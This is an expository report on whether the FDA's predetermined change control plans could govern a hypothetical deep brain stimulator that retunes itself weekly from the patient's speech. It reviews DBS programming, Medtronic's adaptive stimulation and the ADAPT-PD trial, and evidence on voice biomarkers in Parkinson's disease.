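# Using the FDA's predetermined change control plans to govern a brain stimulator that tunes itself from the patient's voice

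## Deep brain stimulation and how the FDA approves changes to it

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an implanted pulse generator sends electrical pulses through thin leads to a chosen brain region. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, once drugs no longer control the symptoms steadily. In the United States, a company normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it wants to change such a device in a way that affects its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company avoid repeated applications by describing later changes in advance, along with the method for making and testing each one. The FDA authorizes the plan together with the device.

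Whether such a plan could govern an implanted stimulator that retunes itself week after week from its patient's voice depends as much on how the treatment works as on the law.

### The implant and its settings

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for Medtronic's DBS system describes three main implanted parts: the leads, the pulse generator, and the extensions that connect them. The surgeon passes the leads through holes drilled in the skull and usually places the generator under the skin of the chest. A clinician adjusts the generator with an external programmer. The patient has a second programmer, which can change the stimulation only within limits the clinician sets.

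The FDA first approved this system on July 31, 1997, for tremor, with a lead in the thalamus on one side of the brain. In 2002 it added two targets for Parkinson's disease, the subthalamic nucleus and the internal globus pallidus. Both are small structures in the brain's movement circuits, and surgeons implant leads in them on both sides. The current indication covers people who have had Parkinson's for at least four years and still respond to levodopa, the standard drug, but whose symptoms are not adequately controlled with medication.

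The stimulation that tissue receives depends on four settings, three of which describe the pulses. *DBS Programming*, a review of clinical practice, defines amplitude as the intensity of stimulation, pulse width as the duration of each pulse, and frequency as the rate at which pulses arrive. Most current systems measure amplitude in milliamperes (mA). Amplitude multiplied by pulse width gives the charge in a pulse, so 2.5 mA for 60 microseconds delivers 150 nanocoulombs. At 130 pulses a second (130 Hz), pulses of that length take up less than 1% of the time.

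The fourth setting is the choice of contact. A lead typically has four levels of metal contacts near its tip, and on many newer leads the middle two levels are each split into three segments. Activating one segment directs the current toward one side. Activating a neighboring level as well makes the stimulated region taller, which improves tremor or involuntary movements in some patients, as *Image-guided optimization of current steering in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* describes. Increasing the stimulation strength also widens the region. Past a certain point, the current reaches nerve fibers unrelated to the symptoms and may cause tingling, muscle contractions or slurred speech.

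### How clinicians program it today

Finding good settings is mostly trial and error. In the standard procedure, called the monopolar review, the clinician tests one contact at a time, with the generator's metal case completing the circuit. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, a review, describes the usual routine. The clinician keeps the pulse width at 60 microseconds and the frequency at 130 Hz, raises the strength in steps of 0.5 mA, and notes the lowest strength that helps and the lowest that causes side effects. The gap between these two thresholds is the therapeutic window, and the contact with the widest window is usually the one to use.

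The clinician judges benefit largely by rigidity, bending and straightening the patient's wrist to feel how stiff it is. Rigidity responds within seconds, and fatigue or poor cooperation distorts it less than other signs. In the study *Reduced Programming Time and Strong Symptom Control Even in Chronic Course*, an expert narrowed down the thresholds in steps of 0.1 mA, and the team then set the stimulation 0.5 mA below the point where side effects began. Another group starts at 0.5 mA and gradually raises the current while reducing the patient's medication.

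Clinics differ on when to begin programming the stimulator. Some start a week after surgery. *Developing a Deep Brain Stimulation Neuromodulation Network for Parkinson Disease* reports waiting two to three weeks for swelling to go down. *A New Application of Functional Zonal Image Reconstruction in Programming* reports waiting four weeks, because the operation itself brings a temporary improvement that would confuse the test. Its patients come in after at least 12 hours without dopaminergic medication.

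The slow arrival of some benefits matters more for any automatic system. Tremor often improves in the clinic, but other Parkinson's symptoms may take a week to several months to improve after the device is first set, and the network's clinicians schedule the second visit six to eight weeks after switching it on. A quick test of the wrist is therefore only a partial guide to how the patient will do on a given setting. Software that revised its settings every week would often evaluate a setting before its full effect had appeared.

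### Why automatic tuning is attractive

Parkinson's symptoms also change within a single day. Levodopa makes up for missing dopamine, the brain chemical whose loss drives the disease, and its effect wears off between doses. According to figures the FDA cites, these "off" periods can begin within two years of starting the drug, and about 40% of patients develop dyskinesia, or involuntary movement, after taking it for four to six years. A patient may be stiff and slow before a dose and restless an hour after it.

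Fixed stimulation keeps the same settings until a clinician or the patient changes them, so a strength that suits the low point before a dose may be too much at the peak. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that many people get limited benefit from conventional DBS and experience side effects. Adaptive stimulation changes strength automatically in response to a measured signal. Medtronic's version, which the FDA approved in February 2025, uses a signal from the brain.

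A voice-tuned stimulator would take its signal from speech instead. No such product is on the market, so the rest of this report uses a hypothetical device with illustrative numbers. Its pulses are fixed at 60 microseconds and 130 Hz. Its controller, the software that turns a measured signal into stimulation settings, may choose any strength within the range the clinician set for this patient, 2.0 to 3.0 mA, and may change it by at most 0.1 mA a day. Once a week the software refits its model to the patient's recent speech. If something goes wrong, the device falls back to 2.5 mA.

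### The FDA's routes to market

How hard it is to change a device depends on how it reached the market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer.

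DBS systems go through PMA because they can cause serious harm. The FDA lists bleeding in the brain, stroke, permanent neurological injury and death among the risks of implanting a lead. Infection can follow, sometimes as meningitis or a brain abscess, and leads can later break or move. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2026 came through 510(k), so the agency's experience with learning software is mainly with devices outside the class that includes brain implants.

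After approval, a manufacturer files an application called a PMA supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) notes that this threshold is lower than the one for 510(k) devices, which need a new submission only when a change "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use. Manufacturers of PMA devices list changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness in their periodic reports.

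Medtronic has accumulated hundreds of supplements since its original application in the 1990s, and its February 2025 approval is numbered S478. A company can manage that pace when engineers plan each change and release it to everyone at once, but it could not file a supplement for every weekly refit in every patient.

An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets a company or hospital study a significant-risk unapproved device, or a new use of an approved one, in people to gather the evidence needed for approval. It does not permit ordinary sale. Section 360j(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* authorizes the exemption. Anyone who wanted to let a patient's voice adjust a brain stimulator would almost certainly need an IDE first, even if all the hardware were already approved for fixed stimulation.

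### What a change control plan contains

A PCCP is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, gives the hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, making processing 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, and releases the new version without a new submission. Later, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, which needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention doses.

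The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first, the Description of Modifications, lists each planned change and the specifications that the changed device must meet. The manufacturer should state whether software will make a change automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, or people will review it first. It should also state whether a change is global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning it differs between patients or sites. FDA staff advised manufacturers to keep the list short and the changes specific enough to test. They also suggested boundaries for automatic changes. The example device's weekly refit would be both automatic and local.

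The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation, and the procedure for releasing an update. The manufacturer has to put the pass criteria in the protocol before making the change, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results. The protocol needs to give methods for each item in the Description of Modifications, and the FDA suggests a table that links the two.

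In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the modified device with the unmodified version, and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks down. The manufacturer then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together, including their effect on the device's other software and its hardware. This is manageable for a handful of planned releases, but the example device would go through 52 refits a year in each patient.

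### Where the plans came from, and what is law

The FDA introduced the idea of predetermined change control plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on software that uses machine learning. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency had no explicit statutory authority for such plans at the time but allowed companies to include them in applications. Congress granted that authority on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024.

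The agency reissued that guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The revision seems to have been political rather than substantive. The 2024 text took its definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning from an executive order of October 2023, and The FDA Group (2025), in its consultancy newsletter *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The FDA's summary of the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), still describes a plan with the same three parts, available to devices on all three routes.

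Related guidance is less settled. In 2024, the FDA issued a draft of *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, which would extend similar advice to all types of devices. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. Finalizing the 2025 draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finished its own document on PCCPs in August 2026. It has much the same three elements but covers only software.

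Section 515C is the only part of this framework that Congress enacted. Under it, a device with a PMA does not need a supplement for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA "may" approve a plan, so a manufacturer has no right to one. The FDA may also require a plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not function as intended, and performance requirements for the changes. The section applies to every type of device and did not need guidance to take effect.

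The three-part structure, the four subjects of the protocol, and the distinction between local and global changes come from the FDA's guidance, not the statute. The FDA states that its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. After approval, the manufacturer loses most of that freedom, because the exemption covers only changes that are consistent with the approved plan. If a manufacturer skips a test that its protocol requires, it loses the exemption for that change and will probably need a supplement.

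Under the statute, the FDA may approve a plan "if the device remains safe and effective without any change." The Congressional Research Service's summary leaves out "without any change." Those words matter for a device that learns because, as the statute is worded, a manufacturer cannot rely on later updates to fix a device that is not safe and effective when approved. The example device would have to qualify for its PMA with the model frozen at the version first installed, without the weekly refits.

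## Self-adjusting devices the FDA has already approved

The nearest precedent for the example device is Medtronic's adaptive stimulation, which the FDA approved on February 20, 2025, as supplement S478 to the original approval, P960009. The supplement added only a software feature, an optional way of programming implants already on sale. According to the FDA, the patients, the surgery, the brain targets and the stimulation waveform stayed the same.

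### The signal and the two modes

The software responds to the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of nerve cells near an electrode, which is recorded by the same lead that delivers the pulses. In people with Parkinson's, activity between 8 and 30 Hz tends to be strong when they are stiff and slow, and to weaken when levodopa or stimulation takes effect. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* how the implant samples the recording 250 times a second and calculates the power in a 5 Hz band centered on the patient's own peak. One participant's peak was at 16.6 Hz, which gives a band from about 14 to 19 Hz.

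The controller compares that power with one or two thresholds. In dual-threshold mode, it slowly raises the stimulation strength while the power is above the upper threshold, slowly lowers it while the power is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The slow pace suits the rise and fall of levodopa levels over the day. Single-threshold mode is much faster because its designers wanted to interrupt bursts of activity lasting more than half a second, which researchers have linked to symptoms. In this mode, the strength goes straight to its upper limit when the power rises above the threshold and to its lower limit when the power falls below it.

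| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signal high | Strength goes to the upper limit | Strength rises gradually |
| Signal in between | Does not apply | Strength holds |
| Signal low | Strength goes to the lower limit | Strength falls gradually |
| Default ramp time | 250 milliseconds each way | 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down |
| Time past the threshold before a change | 200–500 milliseconds | 1.2–2 seconds |
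| Average limits in the trial | 2.1 and 2.8 mA | 2.1 and 3.0 mA |

The waiting time keeps a brief disturbance, such as a movement or a heartbeat, from triggering a change. After each change, the controller also ignores the signal, by default for 550 milliseconds in single-threshold mode and 2 seconds in dual-threshold mode.

The software accepts limits from 0 to 25.5 mA, so the protection comes from the much narrower range a clinician sets for each patient. In the trial, the upper and lower limits were less than 1 mA apart on average. The example device's range of 2.0 to 3.0 mA is close to what clinicians chose.

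### How the clinician sets the rule

In the set-up Stanslaski and colleagues describe, the clinician first sets the upper limit at the highest safe strength that controls the symptoms with minimal side effects while the patient is off medication. The clinician then sets the lower limit at the lowest strength that still controls the symptoms when the patient is on medication. In earlier experiments the strength could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back.

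The thresholds come from the patient's recordings, again off medication. For dual-threshold mode, the clinician holds stimulation at the lower limit for 30 seconds and uses the average signal as the upper threshold, then holds stimulation at the upper limit and uses that average as the lower threshold. The lower limit gives the upper threshold because weak stimulation leaves the signal high, while strong stimulation suppresses it. For single-threshold mode, the clinician records at 0 mA and at the upper limit, and the default threshold lies 75% of the way between the two averages. The clinician then watches the system work, checks it again once medication has taken effect, and corrects the settings over the following weeks.

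Suppose a patient has limits of 2.0 and 3.0 mA, and the recordings give thresholds of 1.6 and 1.0 microvolts. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the ramp time covers the whole range.) In dual-threshold mode, an afternoon might go like this:

1. The patient is at 2.0 mA when a levodopa dose wears off and the signal climbs to 1.8 microvolts.
2. After two seconds above the upper threshold, the controller starts to raise the strength. Covering 1.0 mA in 2.5 minutes means 0.4 mA a minute.
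3. Ninety seconds later the strength is 2.6 mA and the signal has dropped to 1.5. That is between the thresholds, so the strength stays at 2.6 mA.
4. The next dose takes effect and the signal falls to 0.8. The strength comes down at 0.2 mA a minute, reaches 2.0 mA after three minutes and goes no lower, whatever the signal does.

In single-threshold mode with a threshold of 1.3 microvolts, the rise in the first step would have increased the patient's stimulation current from 2.0 to 3.0 mA in a quarter of a second.

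### The ADAPT-PD trial

Medtronic tested both modes in ADAPT-PD, a trial it ran under an IDE at ten centers, seven of them in the United States. The trial enrolled 85 people who already had the implant, were responding to fixed stimulation and were on stable medication. Their average age was 62, and they had lived with Parkinson's for an average of 12 years. The primary cohort had 68 people, and another 17 used directional stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (*JAMA Neurology*, 2025), the trial's main publication, covers only the primary cohort, so some of its figures differ from the FDA's.

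All participants began with about a month of fixed stimulation. Clinicians then had up to two months to set up and adjust the adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable spent 30 days on each, in random order, and those who found only one acceptable spent 30 days on that one. They knew their stimulation was adaptive but not which mode was running. Afterward they could stay on their preferred mode for about ten more months, and longer if they wished.

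Of the 85 people, 60 entered the evaluation. Twelve had no usable signal at the initial screening, and 70 completed the month of fixed stimulation. In the evaluation, 43 people used both modes and 17 used one. The main analysis included the 45 people from the primary cohort, 35 for single-threshold mode and 40 for dual-threshold mode, with some counted in both.

The primary endpoint was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, meaning hours with symptoms under control and no bothersome involuntary movements. Participants filled in a diary every half hour for at least three days. A participant counted as a success if this time was no shorter with adaptive stimulation than with fixed stimulation, or shorter by no more than a set allowance. The allowance was originally one standard deviation, and Medtronic planned to show that more than half of the participants succeeded. During its review,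 the FDA noticed that calculating the allowance from the sample itself violated the assumptions of the planned statistical test and could make a false finding of success more likely. The allowance was then changed to a stricter two hours a day. Because this change came after the data had been collected, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and drew no formal statistical conclusions from them.

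Even the stricter allowance is generous, because a participant could lose nearly two hours a day and still count as a success, while the FDA considers a gain of one hour a day clinically significant. By this standard, 91.0% succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 78.9% in single-threshold mode, with lower confidence limits of 75.6% and 59.4%.

The average changes are more informative about benefit. In dual-threshold mode, participants gained 1.3 hours of good time a day and had 1.6 fewer hours "off." In single-threshold mode, they gained 0.6 hours and had 0.7 fewer hours "off," and neither change was clinically significant.

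These figures leave out people who had tried a mode and rejected it. Eight of the 43 set up on single-threshold mode, and six of the 46 on dual-threshold mode, found it worked less well than fixed stimulation or had side effects that interfered with their lives. When the FDA counted these people too, the success rates fell to 64.2% and 79.1%. The lower confidence limit for single-threshold mode fell to 46.0%, below the original goal of 50%.

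The order of treatment is another weakness. Everyone had fixed stimulation first and knew when the adaptive period started, so hope, the passage of time or lasting effects of the earlier treatment could account for some of the gain. The *JAMA Neurology* paper concludes that adaptive stimulation was "tolerable, effective, and safe." The FDA found reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for carefully selected patients, but said the study's limitations ruled out a definitive conclusion about whether it works better than fixed stimulation. When the evaluation ended, 44 of the 45 patients in the main analysis chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

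Some of the secondary results are relevant to a device that would listen to speech. Participants rated how much their voice handicapped them, and the average score changed by less than one point in either mode, although individual scores changed by as much as 52 points in one direction and 44 in the other. Participants also wore a movement-tracking watch. Its scores did not correlate with the standard measures, so the large amount of data it collected at home was not a substitute for the diary or the clinician's examination. The FDA suggests that the algorithms may have missed small changes, or that a watch on one wrist could not capture a disease that affects the whole body.

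Adaptive stimulation also delivered 15% less electrical energy in single-threshold mode and 13% less in dual-threshold mode, though the FDA did not consider this clinically significant. Median battery life rose by 5% a year in dual-threshold mode but fell by 4% in single-threshold mode, partly because single-threshold mode is faster and has to sample the signal four times as often.

### Side effects came mostly during set-up

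Investigators recorded 510 adverse events in 67 of the 85 participants and attributed 155 of the events to stimulation. Twenty-three events were serious, and two of those, a fall and a spinal fracture in the same person, counted as device-related. One participant died after choking, and the investigators judged the death unrelated to the device or stimulation.

Stimulation-related events were most common during set-up and adjustment. Four of 85 people (4.7%) had one between enrollment and the end of the month on fixed stimulation, compared with 39 of 70 (55.7%) during set-up and adjustment, most often dyskinesia or worse Parkinson's symptoms. The share fell to 28.3% in the evaluation and stayed near that level through the long-term follow-up and the extension, although those periods lasted much longer. (For the extension, the FDA reports 15 people in its table but 12 in its written conclusions.)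 The count is broad because investigators also logged an event when a participant's observations led to reprogramming. Most of the events resolved, usually after the clinician reprogrammed the device, switched modes or paused adaptation.

Medtronic reports that eight of 35 people on the faster, single-threshold mode had stimulation-related events during the evaluation, compared with five of 40 on dual-threshold mode. None of the events were serious.

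So the worst period came while clinicians were still working out the limits and thresholds. It was also the patients' first experience of adaptive stimulation, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations. But if finding the right rule causes side effects, the example device could keep causing them, because it would revise its rule every week for as long as the patient used it. Participants in ADAPT-PD had a clinician on hand, and the FDA counted 183 visits for stimulation-related events alone, 77 of them during set-up.

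*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a small study outside the trial, followed eight patients through two weeks of fixed stimulation and two weeks of dual-threshold adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which mode they were getting. Overall well-being improved for the group in adaptive mode, three of the eight patients improved clearly, and six chose to keep the adaptive mode. The difficulties were similar to the trial's: clinicians had trouble choosing the signal and setting the thresholds, and electrical artifacts sometimes led to wrong adjustments.

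The FDA identified one such artifact in advance. If a patient has two implanted generators, one could pick up the other's pulses and respond to those instead of to brain signals. Under the labeling, clinicians therefore should not use the adaptive feature in anyone with more than one generator.

### The pause button

Patients can pause adaptive stimulation from their own programmer. Stimulation then continues at a fixed strength that the clinician programmed, much as the example device would fall back to 2.5 mA.

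When the FDA explained why the probable benefits outweighed the risks, it pointed out that patients can always return to fixed stimulation if they feel worse. Clinicians and patients in the trial relied on this option heavily at first, during set-up, when 48 of the 77 visits for side effects involved a pause, compared with 10 of the visits in the evaluation.

Pausing works only if the patient notices a problem and connects it with the stimulator, which is easier when a change takes minutes than when it takes weeks. If the strength rises by 0.4 mA in a minute, the patient may feel a tingle and can report it. The example device would take at least four days to make the same change, and the patient might attribute the result to a bad week. The patient also has to be able to work the programmer, and the trial excluded people who could not, or whose caregivers could not. Before a pause can be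 used to recover from a bad software update, someone or something must detect that the update was bad.

### Code that lay disabled in the body

Medtronic's Percept generators, which the FDA approved in 2020 and 2024, already contained the firmware for adaptive stimulation, but it was disabled and those approvals did not cover it. Version 5.0 of the clinician's programming software could switch it on without any change to the implant, even in patients who had received theirs years before. Patients in Japan had been able to use the feature since May 2020 on the same model of generator.

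Replacing a generator means another operation, so it makes sense for a manufacturer to implant hardware that can do more than its current approval allows. Medtronic still needed approval to run the code already implanted in patients. It had to file a supplement and support it with a clinical trial, even though the firmware did not change. It submitted no new laboratory-bench or animal studies, relying on the earlier ones together with software and electromagnetic testing and the trial.

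S478 also introduced a way to update the firmware of Percept PC generators already implanted in patients. The firmware it installs is identical to a version the FDA had approved under an earlier supplement. The example device would use a similar method to install a model that did not exist when the FDA reviewed the device.

### Insulin pumps and the closed-loop guidance

Adaptive stimulators are among the devices the FDA calls physiologic closed-loop controlled devices, in which a sensor measures something in the body, an algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator delivers energy or a drug in response. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives examples including anesthesia machines, ventilators and automated insulin delivery. Stanslaski and colleagues describe Medtronic's implant in the same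 terms, with the thresholds as its target and levodopa as an outside disturbance.

An automated insulin system adjusts a pump's delivery rate using a glucose measurement that is very close to what the treatment is meant to control. Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's uses a less direct measurement, because it tracks brain activity at a frequency such as 17 Hz while the treatment is meant to relieve symptoms. The FDA asks manufacturers who rely on a substitute measurement to establish how well it tracks what it stands in for across the intended patients. Its example is a pulse oximeter reading used in place of a blood test for a newborn on oxygen. In ADAPT-PD, the diaries provided that kind of check because they recorded how patients were doing independently of the brain signal.

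The limits also differ. For a device that delivers a drug, the FDA expects the manufacturer to explain how the controller keeps delivery within the drug's labeling, including the maximum rate and the total amount over time. With Medtronic's stimulator, the clinician sets the range for each patient. Some insulin systems also recalculate a patient's baseline dose from recent insulin use, using a method the manufacturer fixed beforehand. In that respect they are closer to the example device than Medtronic's stimulator is, although they have a direct measurement to correct them.

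Several of the FDA's recommendations would apply to the example device almost word for word. The agency recommends that manufacturers consider how one patient's response may change over time, for instance as the disease progresses. It also recommends that they identify where a device relies on a single measurement although clinicians would normally examine the whole patient, and ask what happens when a controller makes changes more often than in the studies behind its rules.

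The guidance has gaps on the features that make the example device unusual, its long-term implantation and its use of machine learning. The FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but that long-term use may raise issues outside its scope. It also says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The FDA does ask manufacturers to describe a learned controller's model and training, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. Beyond that, it advises manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan with the agency before they apply.

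### What adapts and what stays fixed

Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025), a press release, says that the technology "continuously adapts to a patient's unique brain activity." This is true of the current, but the rule that determines the current does not adapt. The strength at any moment can be written as

u = f(x, θ)

where u is the strength, x is the recent signal, and θ stands for the settings: the thresholds, limits, ramp times and so on. In Medtronic's stimulator, x changes constantly and u follows it, while θ stays as the clinician left it until the next programming session. The same signal in the same circumstances will produce the same response next month. In the example device, software would change θ every week.

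Medtronic's controller can cover its entire range in a quarter of a second, while the example device would need ten days. The more important difference is how much of each device's behavior the trial evidence covers. ADAPT-PD tested a fixed procedure for choosing θ. A clinician carried it out and checked the result in person, and the trial then observed each patient for at least 30 days on the resulting settings. A trial of the example device could do the same for its first model, but after a few months of refits, each patient would have settings that no clinician had chosen and no trial had observed.

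The clinician-set range would still apply and would prevent the largest errors, but not all harm. Medtronic's controller always stays within the clinician's limits, yet 17 of the 60 people in the evaluation had stimulation-related side effects. A stimulation strength that is safe in general can be wrong for a patient at a particular hour, and a badly fitted model could keep selecting it.

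## What a patient's voice shows about stimulation

The example device would fit its model to speech. More than 90% of people with Parkinson's disease develop speech problems at some stage, according to *Digital speech biomarkers can measure acute effects of levodopa in Parkinson’s disease* (Sousa, Krýže and colleagues, 2025). The muscles of the chest, voice box and mouth move more slowly and over a smaller range, as the limbs do. The voice becomes quiet, flat and breathy, and the consonants blur. Neurologists call this pattern hypokinetic dysarthria.

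### What a phone can extract

Software can calculate dozens of acoustic features from an ordinary phone recording. These are the most common ones:

| Feature | What it measures | Typical change in Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Intensity of the sound, and how much it varies during speech | Quieter and more even |
| Pitch variation | Spread of the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate | Narrower, so speech sounds monotonous |
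| Jitter | Average difference in duration between one vibration and the next, divided by the average duration | Higher, so the voice sounds rough |
| Shimmer | The same calculation for the height of each vibration instead of its duration | Higher |
| Pauses | Length of the silent gaps, or their share of speaking time | Longer |
| Articulation rate | Syllables per second, leaving out the pauses | Slower, with sudden rushes in some patients |

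Jitter measures tiny differences in timing. If a man speaks at 120 Hz, each vibration lasts 8.3 milliseconds, and a jitter of 0.5% means neighboring vibrations differ in length by about 0.04 milliseconds. A recording with the usual 44,100 samples a second has one sample every 0.023 milliseconds, so that difference spans less than two samples.

Researchers normally measure jitter and shimmer while the patient holds a vowel, and the other features while the patient reads aloud or talks freely. Whether a rise in a feature is good or bad can depend on the task. Thies, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state* that levodopa made patients' loudness more variable when they read a text and less variable when they repeated "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they could, and that both changes were improvements.

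### How closely speech follows the motor state

*Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson’s disease severity from longitudinal speech* (2026) recounts that much of the older research tested whether a recording could distinguish people with Parkinson's from healthy people. A controller's patient is already known to have Parkinson's, so the controller has to measure how much better or worse the patient is than last week.

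Levodopa is a convenient test because it can change symptoms within an hour. Thies and colleagues recorded 78 German speakers after at least 12 hours without medication, and again 30 to 40 minutes after a 200 mg dose of levodopa. Average jitter fell from 0.58 to 0.50, shimmer from 3.46 to 3.06, and pause length from 305 to 285 milliseconds. These changes are small compared with the differences between people. The standard deviation of jitter before the dose was 0.36, more than four times the average improvement, so a controller would have to compare each new recording with the same patient's earlier ones.

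The team also trained a classifier to separate recordings made with and without medication, and its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The conditions were favorable, since patients wore a headset microphone 5 cm from the lips in a quiet room and the researchers left out anyone whose motor score improved by less than 30%.

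Sousa and colleagues gave 51 patients in Bern 150% of their usual morning dose. The average score on the standard motor examination, where lower is better, fell from 46 to 22. Eight speech features together explained 60% of the variation in patients' improvement in symptoms other than tremor. When the researchers predicted each patient's improvement from a model fitted to the other 50, the explained variation fell to 37%, with an average error of 6.3 points on a 92-point scale. That error is tolerable when a large dose moves the score by 24 points, but a 0.1 mA step in stimulation would normally move it far less.

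The predictions were moderately good for slowness of movement and a group of symptoms that includes posture and gait. For rigidity and tremor, they were worse than assuming that everyone improved by the average amount. A voice recording therefore could not replace the wrist test that clinicians use in programming.

Another model in the Bern study used the change between two recordings of the same patient to predict whether the patient had switched from "off" to "on" or the other way. It was right 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.86. Having both recordings may be one reason it did better than the classifier in the German study. In both studies, everyone did the "off" test first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. However, ten of the Bern patients repeated the "off" test after 15 minutes and got similar results.

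Phones can detect voice changes that a clinical examination misses. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* (2026) describes a study of people with early, untreated Parkinson's. A phone and watch detected reduced pitch even in participants with normal clinical speech ratings, but the same measurements showed no progression over a year.

### What stimulation does to the voice

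Levodopa reaches the whole brain, while a stimulator acts on the tissue around its contacts, which can include fibers that control speech. The levodopa studies therefore can't establish how the voice responds to a change in stimulation current.

The proposal closest to the example device is Phi, Janarthanan and colleagues' *Voice Biomarker Identification for Effects of Deep-Brain Stimulation on Parkinson's Disease* (2019). They used a smartphone at arm's length to record five patients at the University of Washington, with stimulation on and off, and hoped the results would lead to a DBS system that could "auto-tune itself" from the voice. Six of 88 acoustic features differed significantly between the two states, but at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five such differences on average.

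The share of time patients spent pausing had a correlation of −0.6 with their motor scores, so they paused more when their symptoms were milder. Thies and colleagues found the opposite with levodopa. Five people are too few to show whether the contradiction is real, especially as the researchers did not control medication, which ranged from the equivalent of 75 to 2,000 mg of levodopa a day. The study is a reason to collect more data, as the researchers themselves say.

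In *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, Suppa and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger sample of 50 patients with stimulation, 51 on medication alone and 108 healthy people. Each held the vowel "e" for at least five seconds into a phone about 30 cm away. A classifier using 20 features told the two patient groups apart with 87% accuracy. This result shows only that the voices differed, but clinicians also rated the stimulated patients' voices as worse, even though the two groups had similar overall motor scores. Among the stimulated patients, those on frequencies above 100 Hz had worse voice ratings than those on lower frequencies, again with similar motor scores. The example device would stay at 130 Hz, which is in the higher range.

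The paper concludes that stimulation "deteriorates speech," but a comparison of different people at one moment can't prove that. The researchers tried to match the groups, but doctors had chosen who received an implant. The researchers also recorded the implanted patients only with stimulation on, so the 87% doesn't show whether one person's voice would change if stimulation rose from 2.4 to 2.5 mA.

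*Effects of STN-DBS treatment on voice characteristics in patients with Parkinson's Disease* (2026) compared the voices of 23 patients in Tianjin before and after surgery, and its results were more favorable. Tested without medication, the patients had better jitter and shimmer three and six months after surgery than before it. Their own ratings of their voices also improved at three months, but at six months the ratings no longer differed significantly from those before surgery. An acoustic improvement that patients don't notice would be a poor target for a controller.

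*Direct subthalamic nucleus stimulation influences speech and voice quality in Parkinson's disease* (Bobin, Sulzer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of stimulation strength. The team tested 38 patients who were awake and off medication during implant surgery. The patients counted from one to ten while the team stimulated different points at strengths from 0 to 5.5 mA, which produced 434 samples. Low to medium strengths gave the best balance of effects. Stimulation on the right side of the brain improved articulation and voice quality, while on the left the only benefit to the voice was in its loudness.

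These effects were immediate and came from temporary test electrodes, and the surgical plan determined which points and strengths each patient received. The currents don't translate directly to a permanent lead used at home. Still, the researchers changed the strength and then checked the patient's voice, as the example device would.

The broadest current evidence is Tripoliti, Tsuboi and colleagues' *Speech and Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease, Essential Tremor, and Dystonia* (2026), a review of 184 studies, 131 of them in Parkinson's. The reviewers pooled four studies comparing 252 patients who had stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus with 125 who had only medication. After one to two years, the stimulated patients were 0.24 standard deviations harder to understand (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.46). The average effect is small, and the reviewers stress that decline is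 neither universal nor inevitable.

The review also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Stimulation often makes a held vowel louder and steadier but makes connected speech less precise and less fluent. Researchers have used the held vowel more than any other task, although patients need connected speech to be understood.

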